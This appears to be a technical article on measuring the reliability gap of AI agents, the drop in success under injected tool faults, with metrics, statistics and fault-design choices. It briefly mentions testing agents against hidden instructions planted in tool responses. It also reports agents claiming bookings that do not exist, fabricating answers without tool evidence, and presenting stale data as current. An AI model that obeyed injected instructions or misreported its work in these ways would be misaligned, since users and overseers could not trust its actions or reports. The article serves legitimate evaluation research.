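# Reliability gaps: measuring and testing the difference between nominal and stressed performance

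## Nominal performance, stressed performance and the gap between them

A reliability gap is the performance a system loses when its working conditions change from ordinary to disturbed. The idea applies to any system that has to work under conditions it does not control. Most recent measurements are of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to run a search, update a database or make a payment.

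An agent that books flights might search for a flight, hold a seat and confirm the booking, after which a checking program looks in the reservation records for a confirmed seat in the right name. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) includes a test with these steps, and a simple agent passed 87.5% of its runs on the travel tasks while the tools worked. If the confirmation call times out, the agent might try again and succeed, give up, or report a booking that does not exist. It might also book twice, because after a timeout it cannot tell whether the first request went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reproduced this problem of duplicate actions with alerts, support tickets and case records. When crashes and repeated requests interfered with an action, simple set-ups performed it more than once in 117 of 200 cases, while a set-up with a full range of safeguards never did.

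Engineers have long caused faults on purpose to see how a system copes. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, traces agent tests of this kind to fault injection, an old practice in dependable computing, and to chaos engineering. In chaos engineering, which began at Netflix, a company causes controlled failures in its live services to find weaknesses before customers encounter them. Machine-learning researchers also test a fixed system under changed conditions. Gupta lists tests that rotate or blur the images a driving system receives, and others that replace words in a text with near-synonyms.

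### Tasks, runs and conditions

A task is one test item, for example a request to book the cheapest flight to a given city. It comes with a starting state, a set of tools and a rule for deciding whether the job was done. A run is one attempt at a task, and a task can have many runs. The score is the number the rule assigns to a run, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some tests use grades instead. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) scored agents out of 10, and disturbing the tools lowered the average from 8.08 to 3.23.

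The nominal condition is the ordinary working conditions, with no disturbance added by the tester. Ordinary does not mean flawless. Kraishan's undisturbed environments still produced genuine errors now and then, such as messages about failed authentication. The stressed condition is the same tasks with faults or other disturbances added on purpose, where a fault is one disturbance of a named kind, such as a timeout or a missing tool. (Dependability engineers are stricter with the word. For them, as Iannillo and colleagues explain, a failure is the visible departure from what the user of a service expects, and a fault is its cause. A tool server's failure is then a fault from the agent's point of view, which is the sense that matters here.)

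The nominal and stressed conditions should differ only in the disturbance. *BT-Agent* (2026), a study of robot agents, keeps the tasks, the completion requirements and the agent's settings identical across the two. Keeping the completion requirements identical is hard when a tool disappears for good and nothing can replace it, because no agent can then finish the task. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts an orderly stop as a success in that situation. This rule is sensible, but it means that "success" under stress includes an outcome that it does not include under nominal conditions.

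### The gap as a difference of two averages

The reliability gap is the expected nominal score minus the expected stressed score:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{t,r}\,[\,Y(t,\varnothing,r)\,] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{t,f,r}\,[\,Y(t,f,r)\,]$$

Here $Y(t,f,r)$ is the score on task $t$ with fault $f$ in run $r$, and $\varnothing$ means no added fault. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over the variables in its subscript, weighted by how likely each case is. A positive gap means the score drops under stress. For pass/fail scores, the gap is measured in percentage points, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a gap of 20 points, which is 25 percent of the original score. Some other formulas divide the two scores instead of subtracting them.

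*HB-Eval* (Adam, 2025) contains both the term "reliability gap" and the subtraction that defines it. A longer version, *HB-Eval* (Adam, 2026), writes out the averages over tasks and faults. In the 2026 formula, the task, fault and agent fully determine the outcome. But an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on another, so the formula above also averages over runs.

The headline result in the 2025 version is a 43-point gap between a nominal success rate of 85% and a recovery rate of 42% under faults, but these rates measure different things. The paper's recovery measure gives only half credit to an agent that reaches its goal more than two steps after the fault. An agent that completed every task, but always that slowly, would therefore score 50% on recovery. Comparing that score with its success rate would show a large gap even though the agent had not failed any tasks.

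The method of averaging over faults must be chosen as carefully as the score, because one agent can have very different gaps under different faults. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 77% of tasks when its tools worked. Success fell to 49% when a tool returned an error once and to 27% when the error was permanent. When a tool returned plausible but wrong data, success was about 6%, whether this happened once or every time. The gap therefore ranges from 28 to 71 points. The average gap is 55 points if the four kinds of fault are equally likely, but a tester who thinks one-time errors are far more common than wrong data would report a much smaller gap from the same runs. A gap always depends on the fault distribution, meaning the kinds of fault used and the probability, severity and timing of each.

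### An invented example with 40 tasks

The following example uses invented data. A tester runs an agent on each of 40 tasks once in the nominal condition and once in the stressed condition, for 80 runs in all.

| | Passes under stress | Fails under stress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nominally | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Fails nominally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

The agent passes 34 of 40 tasks nominally, or 85%, and 27 of 40 under stress, or 67.5%. The gap is 17.5 points.

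That difference comes entirely from the 13 discordant pairs, the tasks that pass in one condition and fail in the other. The 24 tasks that pass both times and the 3 that fail both times add nothing to it. The discordant pairs include 10 losses and 3 gains, a net loss of 7 tasks in 40. The gains may seem strange, since a timeout should not make it easier to book a flight. A fault can occasionally push an agent onto a better route, but it is more likely that the agent's behavior varies from run to run. If so, this variation probably explains some of the 10 losses too.

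### The true gap, its estimate and three sources of chance

The 17.5 points describe 80 particular runs. The quantity $\Delta$ in the formula is the gap that would emerge from an unlimited number of tasks, runs and faults of the same kind, so nobody observes it directly. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing such tests, describes an evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity, not the quantity itself". The noise in a measured reliability gap comes from three sources.

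One source is the choice of tasks. The tester's 40 booking requests stand in for thousands that customers might make, and a different 40 would have given a different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. People who care only about these 40 tasks, perhaps because they are the whole job, can ignore this source, but few people are in that position.

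Results can also vary between runs when the task and conditions are identical. One cause is that language models usually pick their words partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it and still expected outcomes to vary, because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and the changing load on shared servers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds two other causes, ambiguous instructions, which an agent may interpret differently each time, and differences in the plan it chooses. The amount of variation depends on the agent and the tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, undisturbed. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 only on some attempts. In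 the robot tests of *LEAF* (2026), a second run on a task that the robot had already failed once gave the same pass or fail result as the first in 90% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The third source is chance variation in which faults occur. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each eligible tool step has a set probability of a fault, so one run may have three faults and the next none. The researchers use the same fixed random seeds for every method they compare, which makes the comparison fair, but the resulting faults are still only one of many possible sets. Zhu and colleagues go further and assign a fixed fault to each task, so every model faces the same one. This keeps chance differences in faults from affecting the ranking of models, but it does not show how the same models would have done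 if the fault had occurred in a different tool.

All three sources affect the results in the 40-task example, and one run per task in each condition is not enough to separate them. A task that passed nominally and failed under stress may have failed because of the fault, or because the agent fails that task one time in four even without the fault.

### Inconsistency and worst cases

An agent can be erratic and have no reliability gap. If it passes every task half the time, with or without faults, its nominal and stressed scores are both 50% and the gap is zero. An agent that passes every task on every nominal run and fails every task on every stressed run has a gap of 100 points, even though it is perfectly consistent within each condition. Rabanser and colleagues measure the two properties separately. For consistency, they take each task's pass rate $\hat{p}$ over five runs and average $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$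 over the tasks, which gives 0 if every pass rate is 50% and 1 if the outcome on each task never varies. Across 15 models, consistency was modest at best, while most models scored close to the maximum on the test of resistance to tool faults, though the faults in that test were fairly mild.

Pass^k, a popular measure of repeatability, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of a task. If an agent passes each task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its pass^5 is 59%. Gupta counts this drop from 90% to 59% as one part of a broader "reliability gap". The narrower sense used here excludes it because the working conditions don't change between runs.

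With pass/fail scores, inconsistency makes the estimate of the gap less precise but does not bias it. Under other scoring rules, inconsistency can make the gap look larger than it is. Kraishan scored a faulted run as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs did so, which looks like a loss of 40 points. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the loss associated with the timeout is 3.7 points, which Kraishan could not distinguish from ordinary variation. With a missing tool, the figure fell to 39.9%, a loss of 23 points measured against the same 63.3%. Separating the effect of a fault from ordinary variation here requires a run-to-run baseline, which is the difference between two sets of nominal runs.

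The gap also differs from the worst result an attacker could force, because the formula averages over faults as they occur, while an attacker can choose a fault for each task. In the figures from Zhu and colleagues, the average gap over four kinds of fault was 55 points. An attacker could widen it to 71 points by always choosing the wrong-data fault, or further by matching the fault to the task. Iannillo and colleagues limit their faults to everyday production trouble, "not an intelligent attacker", and Rabanser and colleagues also leave out attacks, so a small gap in either study is not evidence of security.

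The worst result observed in testing falls between average performance and performance under deliberate attack. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside the mean, as the worst case across the random seeds of a simulated, fault-prone data service. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average but scored 0.00 in its worst case, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The worst score also depends on the number of runs, since more runs can lower the minimum but not raise it.

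### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval, p-value

These four terms describe chance variation, and people mix them up constantly.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. In the invented example, the nominal scores are 34 ones and 6 zeros, so the average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}$, or about 0.36. Adding more tasks would not shrink it, because it describes the spread of individual scores.

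The standard error measures how far an estimate, such as an average, would typically fall from the true value across repeats of the whole test. For a plain average of independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which here is $0.36/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.056 (5.6 points). Using four times as many tasks would halve the standard error.

The correct standard error for a test score depends on what would vary if the whole test were repeated. In each session of the coding-agent data in *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent made 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks, and about a fifth of the runs succeeded. If the tasks stay the same and only the runs vary, the standard error is 1.01 points. The textbook formula for 512 independent runs gives 1.75. For a claim about other tasks of the same sort, the standard error is roughly 3 points, because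 most of the variation lies between tasks and there are only 128 of them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints a conference checklist that requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around an estimate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. A common rough version is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of about 74% to 96% for the nominal score in the example. Bars of one standard error each way, as in the charts of Rabanser and colleagues, are about half as wide and would contain the true value roughly two times in three.

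A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from "no difference" as the observed data if there is no true difference. Kraishan's missing-tool result has a p-value below 0.001, so run-to-run variation alone would very rarely produce such a drop. For timeouts, the p-value was at least 0.117 after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Variation alone could easily produce a drop of that size, and so could a small real loss. A p-value is not the probability that the gap is zero, and a high one does not show that the faults did no harm.

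## Ways to define the gap

The reliability gap is the nominal success rate $p_N$ minus the stressed success rate $p_S$. A tester can also express the same loss as a ratio or on an odds scale, and the choice can change which of two systems looks more fragile. The table applies five formulas to the invented 40-task example, where the agent passes 85% of tasks under nominal conditions and 67.5% under stress.

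| Formula | Definition | 40-task example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | $p_N - p_S$ | 17.5 points |
| Share retained | $p_S / p_N$ | 79.4% |
| Relative drop | $1 - p_S / p_N$ | 20.6% |
| Failure multiplier | $(1 - p_S)/(1 - p_N)$ | 2.17 |
| Difference in log-odds | $\ln\frac{p_N}{1-p_N} - \ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}$ | 1.00 |

### What each formula measures

The difference gives the number of extra failures per 100 tasks. If a company sends 1,000 bookings through disturbed conditions, a gap of 17.5 points means about 175 more failures than usual. The difference is also the only one of the five definitions for which the gap over a set of tasks is the mean of the gaps on the individual tasks. Its weakness is that the same difference can correspond to very different relative increases in failures. A fall in success rate from 99% to 94% makes failures six times as common, while a fall from 55% to 50%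 makes them 11% more common.

The share retained and the relative drop measure how much of its ordinary performance a system keeps and how much it loses, so they add up to 100%. They are useful for graded scores, where a point has no obvious meaning. Iannillo and colleagues report that faults cut the score for task completion by 60%, for tool selection by 59% and for planning by 67%, and readers can compare these figures without studying each grading scheme. A ratio only makes sense if zero on the scale means that the agent achieved nothing. On a scale whose lowest grade is 1, the fall in task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 would be 69% of the possible drop, not 60%.

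A fall in a success rate can be given in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate, and the two are easy to confuse. When Gupta reworded the requests given to agents, their success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12%, which Gupta calls "an 8.8% decline". The fall is 8.8 percentage points, or 9.0% of the starting rate. The slip is harmless here because the starting rate is close to 100%, but from a starting rate of 40%, a fall of 8.8 points would be a relative drop of 22%.

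A worse problem appears when testers compute the relative drop for each task and then average the results. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) examines this version, known as performance drop rate. A task whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop of 87.5%, but one whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop of −700%, so one improvement can outweigh several losses in the average. If the nominal score is zero and the stressed score is not, the drop is undefined, and earlier studies left such tasks out of the average.

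In the 40-task example, the only tasks left out are the three that the agent failed under nominal conditions but passed under stress. Each of the ten losses counts as a 100% drop, while the 24 double passes and, by convention, the three double failures count as 0%. The average drop over the remaining 37 tasks is 27%, compared with 20.6% when calculated from the overall success rates. Ackerman and colleagues instead propose an effect size called Cohen's h, which is symmetric and always defined.

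The failure multiplier matters most to the people who have to deal with the failures. Gupta's result was a 9% drop in success rate, but failures nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% of runs to 11.9%. The multiplier is unstable for good systems, though, because it divides by a small number. If the agent in the 40-task example had failed four tasks nominally instead of six, its multiplier would be 3.25 instead of 2.17. With no nominal failures, the multiplier would be undefined.

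The odds of success are the number of passes per failure. In the example they fall from 5.7 (34 passes to 6 failures) to 2.1 (27 to 13), a factor of 2.7, whose natural logarithm is the 1.00 in the table. Taking logarithms stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. This formula is suitable if a given stress divides the odds by the same factor whatever the system's initial success rate. If that factor were 2.25, an agent at 99% would fall to 97.8%, one at 90% to 80%, and one at 50% to 31%.

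Few people find log-odds intuitive, and many mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of failure rates. Averaging across tasks is a problem here too, because it can understate the change in odds. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and stress divides the odds of success on every task by 3. The overall success rate falls from 72.5% to 55.7%, which divides the overall odds by only 2.1.

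### A reversal

Suppose that system X falls from 90% to 80% under stress, and system Y from 50% to 42%.

| | Points lost | Relative drop | Failure multiplier | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (90% to 80%) | 10 | 11.1% | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Y (50% to 42%) | 8 | 16.0% | 1.16 | 0.32 |

X loses more in points and in log-odds, and its failures double while Y's rise by 16%. But Y loses a larger share of its nominal performance. A vendor of either system could therefore pick a formula that makes the other look more fragile on the same data.

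These measures also disagree on real results. In tests by Ackerman and colleagues, small changes in wording and format lowered Flan-UL2's score from 97% to 95% on reading-comprehension questions and Granite-Chat's from 20% to 18% on factual questions. Both models lost 2 points, but Granite-Chat had the larger relative drop in score (10%, compared with 2%), while Flan-UL2 had the larger relative rise in failures (roughly two thirds, compared with 2.5%).

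The formulas can give different rankings of two systems only when the systems' nominal scores differ. If two versions of an agent both pass 85% of tasks nominally, the one with the lower stressed score has the larger gap under all five formulas. An engineer testing a new retry rule that leaves nominal performance unchanged can therefore use whichever formula is easiest to explain.

### Floors and ceilings

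A system that passes 10% of its tasks under nominal conditions can lose at most 10 percentage points under stress. This floor effect can make the weakest system in a comparison look the most reliable, and a system that fails every task has no gap at all. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analysis, reports the gap between succeeding at least once in three attempts and succeeding all three times. For GLM-5.3-Flash, this gap was 0.229 on one group of 48 tasks and 0.000 on another group of 18, because the model never solved any of the 18. This gap does not involve stress, but the same floor effect applies to gaps that do.

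A fault can also be so severe that every agent scores near 0% under stress. Each agent's gap in points is then close to its nominal score, so ranking agents from smallest gap to largest reverses their nominal ranking. The relative drop doesn't distinguish the agents, because it is close to 100% for all of them.

Guessing can inflate the share of its score that a model retains under stress. Random guessing gets about half of a set of yes/no questions right, so a model that falls from 90% to 50% retains 56% of its score but may only be guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores before dividing corrects for this. Agents can also guess. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 cases in 450 under faults where an agent gave a plausible answer with no evidence from its tools. Because such answers raise the stressed score, they also report a version that counts an answer only if the agent also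 used its tools to a minimum standard.

At the other end, a test may be too easy to show much loss. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares a plain agent with one whose tool calls go through a checking wrapper. On a customer account activation task, the plain agent's success rate fell from 92% at the low fault level to 64% at the high one, while the wrapped agent's stayed at 100%. On an invoice task, the plain agent scored 100%, 96% and 96% as faults increased, so a test using only that task would have shown almost no benefit from the wrapper.

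Scores near a measure's ceiling also hide differences between models. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the share of nominal performance a model retains under stress, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or their format changed, but rewording the instructions still separated the models. The researchers call this pattern counterintuitive. It may be a real property of the models, but it would also appear if the faults were too mild and the rewordings were not.

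### Other quantities called a reliability gap

Several papers use "reliability gap" for a quantity that involves no stress. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose each computer-system failure several times. They define the reliability gap as the share of cases an agent solves in at least one of k runs minus the share it solves in most runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, at 32 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest, at 14. Gemini 3 Flash solved 89% of cases at least once, but only 51% on every run.

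*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) applies the term to an even wider contrast, between the 97% of tasks passed at least once in three tries and the 34% passed three times in a row. It calls this 63-point difference "a massive, hidden reliability gap". Both figures follow from a 70% success rate on each try. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) works through the same numbers for a flight-rebooking task, where the chance of at least one pass in three is $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%, and the chance of three passes is $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. The gap therefore adds no information beyond the success rate, and it doesn't measure the effect of a change in conditions.

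*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes what these measures show. If an agent passes a task with probability $\rho$, then $\rho$ describes a typical single attempt. Pass@k, the probability of at least one pass in k attempts, is $1-(1-\rho)^k$ and shows whether the agent can succeed with retries. Pass^k is $\rho^k$ and shows whether success is reproducible.

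The difference between two of these measures depends heavily on k. For the agent that passes 70% of the time, pass@k minus pass^k is 63 points with three runs and 97 points with ten. When k goes from three to nine, the version used by Jha and colleagues shrinks from 19 points to 10 for an agent that passes 70% of the time, but grows from 43 to 72 for one that passes 40% of the time.

The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 also depends on how an agent's success rate varies across tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent has a 0.2 probability of passing each of three quarters of its tasks and a 0.8 probability of passing each of the rest, for an average of 35%. Its pass@3 is 48 points higher than its pass^3. An agent with a 0.35 probability of passing each task has the same average, but the difference is 68 points.

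*When Agents Fail* (2026) uses the more neutral name "repeated-run gap" for the best score of four runs minus their average. The gap was positive in all 76 combinations of model and agent software, as it must be unless all four runs score the same. It reached 19.4 points for one combination on a set of programming tasks. The size of the gap shows how much a user could gain by running the agent four times and picking the best result, provided the user can recognise it.

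These all measure inconsistency, not loss under stress. Adam's "capability–reliability gap", defined as nominal capability minus operational reliability, is closer to the sense used here. It is a difference between conditions as long as both terms use the same scoring rule.

### Mean minus worst case

Zhang and colleagues define the reliability gap as the static mean minus the worst result at the hardest level. This definition does involve stress, but it changes two things at once: the conditions, and the statistic that summarises them. Adding and subtracting the stressed mean separates the two:

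$$\bar{Y}_N - \min Y_S = (\bar{Y}_N - \bar{Y}_S) + (\bar{Y}_S - \min Y_S)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_N$ and $\bar{Y}_S$ are the mean scores in the two conditions. The first bracket is the ordinary reliability gap. The second is the difference between the average stressed score and the worst one, which is above zero for any agent whose results vary, even if it handles faults well.

The distance between the mean and the worst result grows with the number of random seeds, meaning the number of repeats with different random draws. Suppose a pass/fail agent succeeds 90% of the time, with or without stress. Its worst result over ten seeds is a pass only if all ten runs pass, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the expected minimum is also 0.35. Subtracting it from the mean of 0.90 gives an apparent gap of 55 points, although the true gap is zero. Five seeds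 would give a gap of 31 points and fifty seeds 89, so testing the same agent more thoroughly makes it look less reliable.

The same is true of graded scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of fifty is 2.2 below.

The largest gap found by Zhang and colleagues, 0.930 for GPT-5, is mostly due to one run. GPT-5's mean over 50 runs was 0.930 and its lowest score was 0.000, which occurred once. Without that run, the mean would be 0.949, the minimum 0.800 and the gap 0.15. The mean and the minimum also come from the same 50 runs, all on tasks with faults, so the gap measures spread under stress and does not compare stressed performance with nominal performance.

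*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, presents two quantities that raise the same issue. The first is the mean success rate over all perturbed versions of the tasks. The second is the average, over tasks, of each task's worst outcome across its perturbed versions. With pass/fail scores, a task's worst outcome is a pass only if every version passes, so the second quantity is pass^k with k equal to the number of versions. For the 90% agent with ten versions of each task, the two quantities would be 90% and 35%, even if the perturbations had no effect.

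### The case for tail measures

Worst-case results are sensitive to the number of runs, so they need careful handling, but they should not be ignored. Ten slightly bad runs can have the same mean as a set with one disastrous run, and the difference matters for an agent that can delete records or move money. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it as a breach of a hard limit. With averaging, an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would look fine.

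Their safety score still averages over runs, because it equals 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An agent that commits a violation of maximum severity in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits violations a tenth as severe in 10% of runs. Anyone worried about rare, severe violations therefore has to look at frequency and severity separately.

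A common compromise between the mean and the minimum is the mean of the worst fifth of runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Unlike the minimum, it estimates a fixed feature of the score distribution, so it doesn't keep falling as the tester adds runs, and a single bad result affects it less. Zhang and colleagues report both measures. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost equal means (0.930 and 0.924), but the means of their worst fifths were 0.720 and 0.799.

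A single bad run can still change the result, however. GPT-5's worst fifth, ten of its 50 runs, consisted of the single zero and nine scores of 0.8. If the zero had been another 0.8, its figure would have been 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku's. GPT-5 was ahead on another measure from the same paper, the share of runs that score at least 0.9, with 72% to Haiku's 60%. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on whether a merely decent result is good enough.

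For pass/fail scores pooled across tasks, the mean of the worst fifth gives no information beyond the success rate. If an agent passes 90% of runs, half of the runs in its worst fifth are failures, so the mean is 50%. If it passes 80% or fewer, the mean is zero. A tail measure is useful when scores are graded, or when each task has enough runs to estimate its own pass rate. In the second case, the tester can report the average pass rate on the worst fifth of tasks.

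A tail measure can also become a proper gap if the tester computes it in both conditions with the same number of runs. The worst of ten nominal runs minus the worst of ten stressed runs has an expected value of zero for an agent that stress does not affect, because the bias is the same in both conditions and cancels. Zhang and colleagues ran three models with ten seeds at each of several constant levels of disturbance, which allows such a comparison. The distance from the mean to the worst run was zero for every model at level 0 and between 0.12 and 0.21 at the highest level. The number of seeds was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the increase.

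### A curve over stress levels

A single gap compares only two points on the curve of success rate against stress. Two agents could both fall from 90% to 70% success when a fifth of their tool calls fail. When only a tenth fail, one might already be down to 80% while the other is still at 90%. Both have the same 20-point gap at the higher failure rate, but the second agent is much better for a service where failures are usually rare.

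Gupta extends the idea to a "reliability surface", which gives the probability of k successes in a row for each combination of rewording and fault intensity. Three measures summarize the surface: the volume under it, its slope in each direction, and the critical threshold at which reliability drops below a level the user can accept. The threshold is often the most useful because it can be used as an operating rule, such as switching the agent off when more than a tenth of calls are failing.

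Gupta tested only two fault intensities, 0 and 0.2, so the slope is the difference in performance divided by 0.2 and doesn't show how performance changes between those two intensities. The simple ReAct agent lost 7.5 percentage points over that range, and a Reflexion agent, which reviews its own mistakes, lost 10. These losses give slopes of −0.38 and −0.50 per unit of intensity. The paper reports the same two figures as slopes per 0.1, which would be ten times as steep. The volume formula covers intensities from 0 to 1, most of which lie outside the tested range.

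The horizontal axis can show any stress that varies in amount. Xu suggests limits on the number of words a model may process or the number of tool calls it may make. In *When Agents Fail*, GPT-5.5 with the Codex agent software scored lower when the pool of skills to choose from grew from 200 to 900. The curve should start at no added stress. The account-activation test had no fault-free level, so the 28 points the plain agent lost between low and high faults may understate its full gap.

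Measuring a curve takes more runs than measuring a single gap. Testing 40 tasks at five levels takes 200 runs, and each point is still as uncertain as any success rate from 40 runs, so small bumps are common. On the invoice task, for example, the wrapped agent scored 100%, 96% and 100% as the faults got worse, which doesn't show that high faults are easier than medium ones. If the tester knows how often each level occurs in practice, they can average the losses, weighted by those frequencies, to get a single reliability gap.

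### Which definition fits which decision

For choosing between systems, the gap is often the wrong number altogether. X loses more points than Y, but it passes 80% of tasks under stress and Y passes 42%, so a buyer whose tools fail constantly should take X. When disturbances affect only a share q of the work, the expected success rate is

$$(1-q)\,p_N + q\,p_S \;=\; p_N - q\,(p_N - p_S)$$

The best argument for making the difference in points the default is that it appears in this formula. If 5% of bookings happen under stressed conditions, the agent in the 40-task example will pass 84.1% overall instead of 85%. That is about 88 extra failures per 10,000 bookings, and a manager can weigh their cost against the price of a fix.

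A manager who has to staff a help desk during an outage needs the failure multiplier, since 2.17 times as many failures means about 2.17 times as many calls. The relative drop suits graded scores with a meaningful zero, especially when the scores use different scales. Researchers who want to know whether a fault affects strong and weak systems equally can use log-odds, which floors and ceilings distort less, as long as no score is 0% or 100%.

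If a single bad run can do lasting damage, evaluators should report a tail measure and the number of harmful runs alongside the average. The tail measure should use the same number of runs in nominal and stressed conditions. If the fault rate is unknown or will vary, a curve of performance loss against fault rate lets each user find the loss at the rate relevant to them.

The definition of the gap should also account for retries. Jha and colleagues point out that pass@k can be enough when answers are easy to check, as with code that comes with a test suite, because the user can keep sampling until something passes. The relevant gap is then nominal pass@k minus stressed pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the user would make. The relevant k is 1 for a diagnosis that can only be checked by acting on a live system, or for a payment that goes out on the first attempt.

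## Choosing the faults and how often they occur

The size of a reliability gap depends on which faults the tester causes, how often they occur and when. One tester might make every tenth tool call time out, while another might occasionally make a tool return a wrong price. The same agent can have a large gap in one test and almost none in the other. A full description of the stressed condition therefore includes each kind of fault, its probability, severity, timing and duration, and whether anything alerts the agent to it.

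### Kind, severity, persistence and timing

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and disturbed their tools in five ways, with 45 runs for each.

| What the tool does | Correct runs out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Replies slowly | 45 |
| Returns an obviously garbled value | 37 |
| Refuses the connection | 31 |
| Returns a slightly wrong value | 20 |
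| Never replies | 15 |

More severe faults don't always do more harm. The garbled values were further from the truth than the slightly wrong ones, but the agents usually noticed the garbling, ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves. Slow tools did no harm because each run had a limit of 60 seconds. With a shorter limit, the same delay would have counted as a timeout. With a tool that never replied, the agents gave 15 correct answers, all in runs where they didn't call the tool, so the fault never took effect.

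Iannillo used faults that lasted for the whole run, but notes that most production incidents are brief. Persistent faults can be much harder to recover from. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made the first tool call of each task time out. A small model trained for tool use recovered in 47.7% of cases when the timeout occurred once, but in only 14.6% when it recurred on retries.

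If a tester draws faults at random for each call, blind retrying can look like good judgment, because the fault may happen to disappear. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing in advance what each run requires. In some runs, a retry can succeed. In others, one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the rest, every route is blocked and the right response is to stop and report the problem. The paper uses this last type only in training, because its scoring rules give no credit for stopping.

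The damage a fault does depends on when it occurs. A timeout during a flight search causes a delay of a few seconds, but one during the confirmation can lead to a duplicate booking. Zhou and colleagues always put runtime errors on the first call, so that every model encounters them at the same point. This makes the models comparable but doesn't show what happens when a fault occurs after ten successful calls. A fault's effect can also depend on earlier faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which the effect changed over successive failures, and recommends that testers declare their list of faults and place them where the designers claim protection.

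### Faults that give no signal

An agent can tell that something is wrong from a timeout or an error message, but not from an outdated price. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 12 kinds of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The software runs the agent with working tools and records every tool response. It then reruns the agent with the recorded responses, changing exactly one, so any difference in behavior should come from that change. A developer can then test a fix against the same fault.

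The agents handled open failures, such as timeouts and refused permissions, correctly in an average of 9.2 scenarios out of 10. They did equally well when a response or tool description contained an attack, such as a hidden instruction. When the data were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, the average fell to 4.75, and every agent did worst in this group. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. An agent passed a scenario if it dealt with the fault properly, for example by warning that a figure might be old, so the scores describe behavior under stress, and subtracting them from an ordinary success rate would not give a reliability gap.

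Open faults can do more harm than silent ones. Chen and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-4B, passed 34% of runs with factually wrong tool responses but only 6% of runs with server errors. In their test, a server error stops the call from taking effect, while a silent fault changes only what the agent reads afterwards, so an agent that has already sent the right instruction can still pass. The harm from wrong data probably depends on whether the rest of the task uses the corrupted value.

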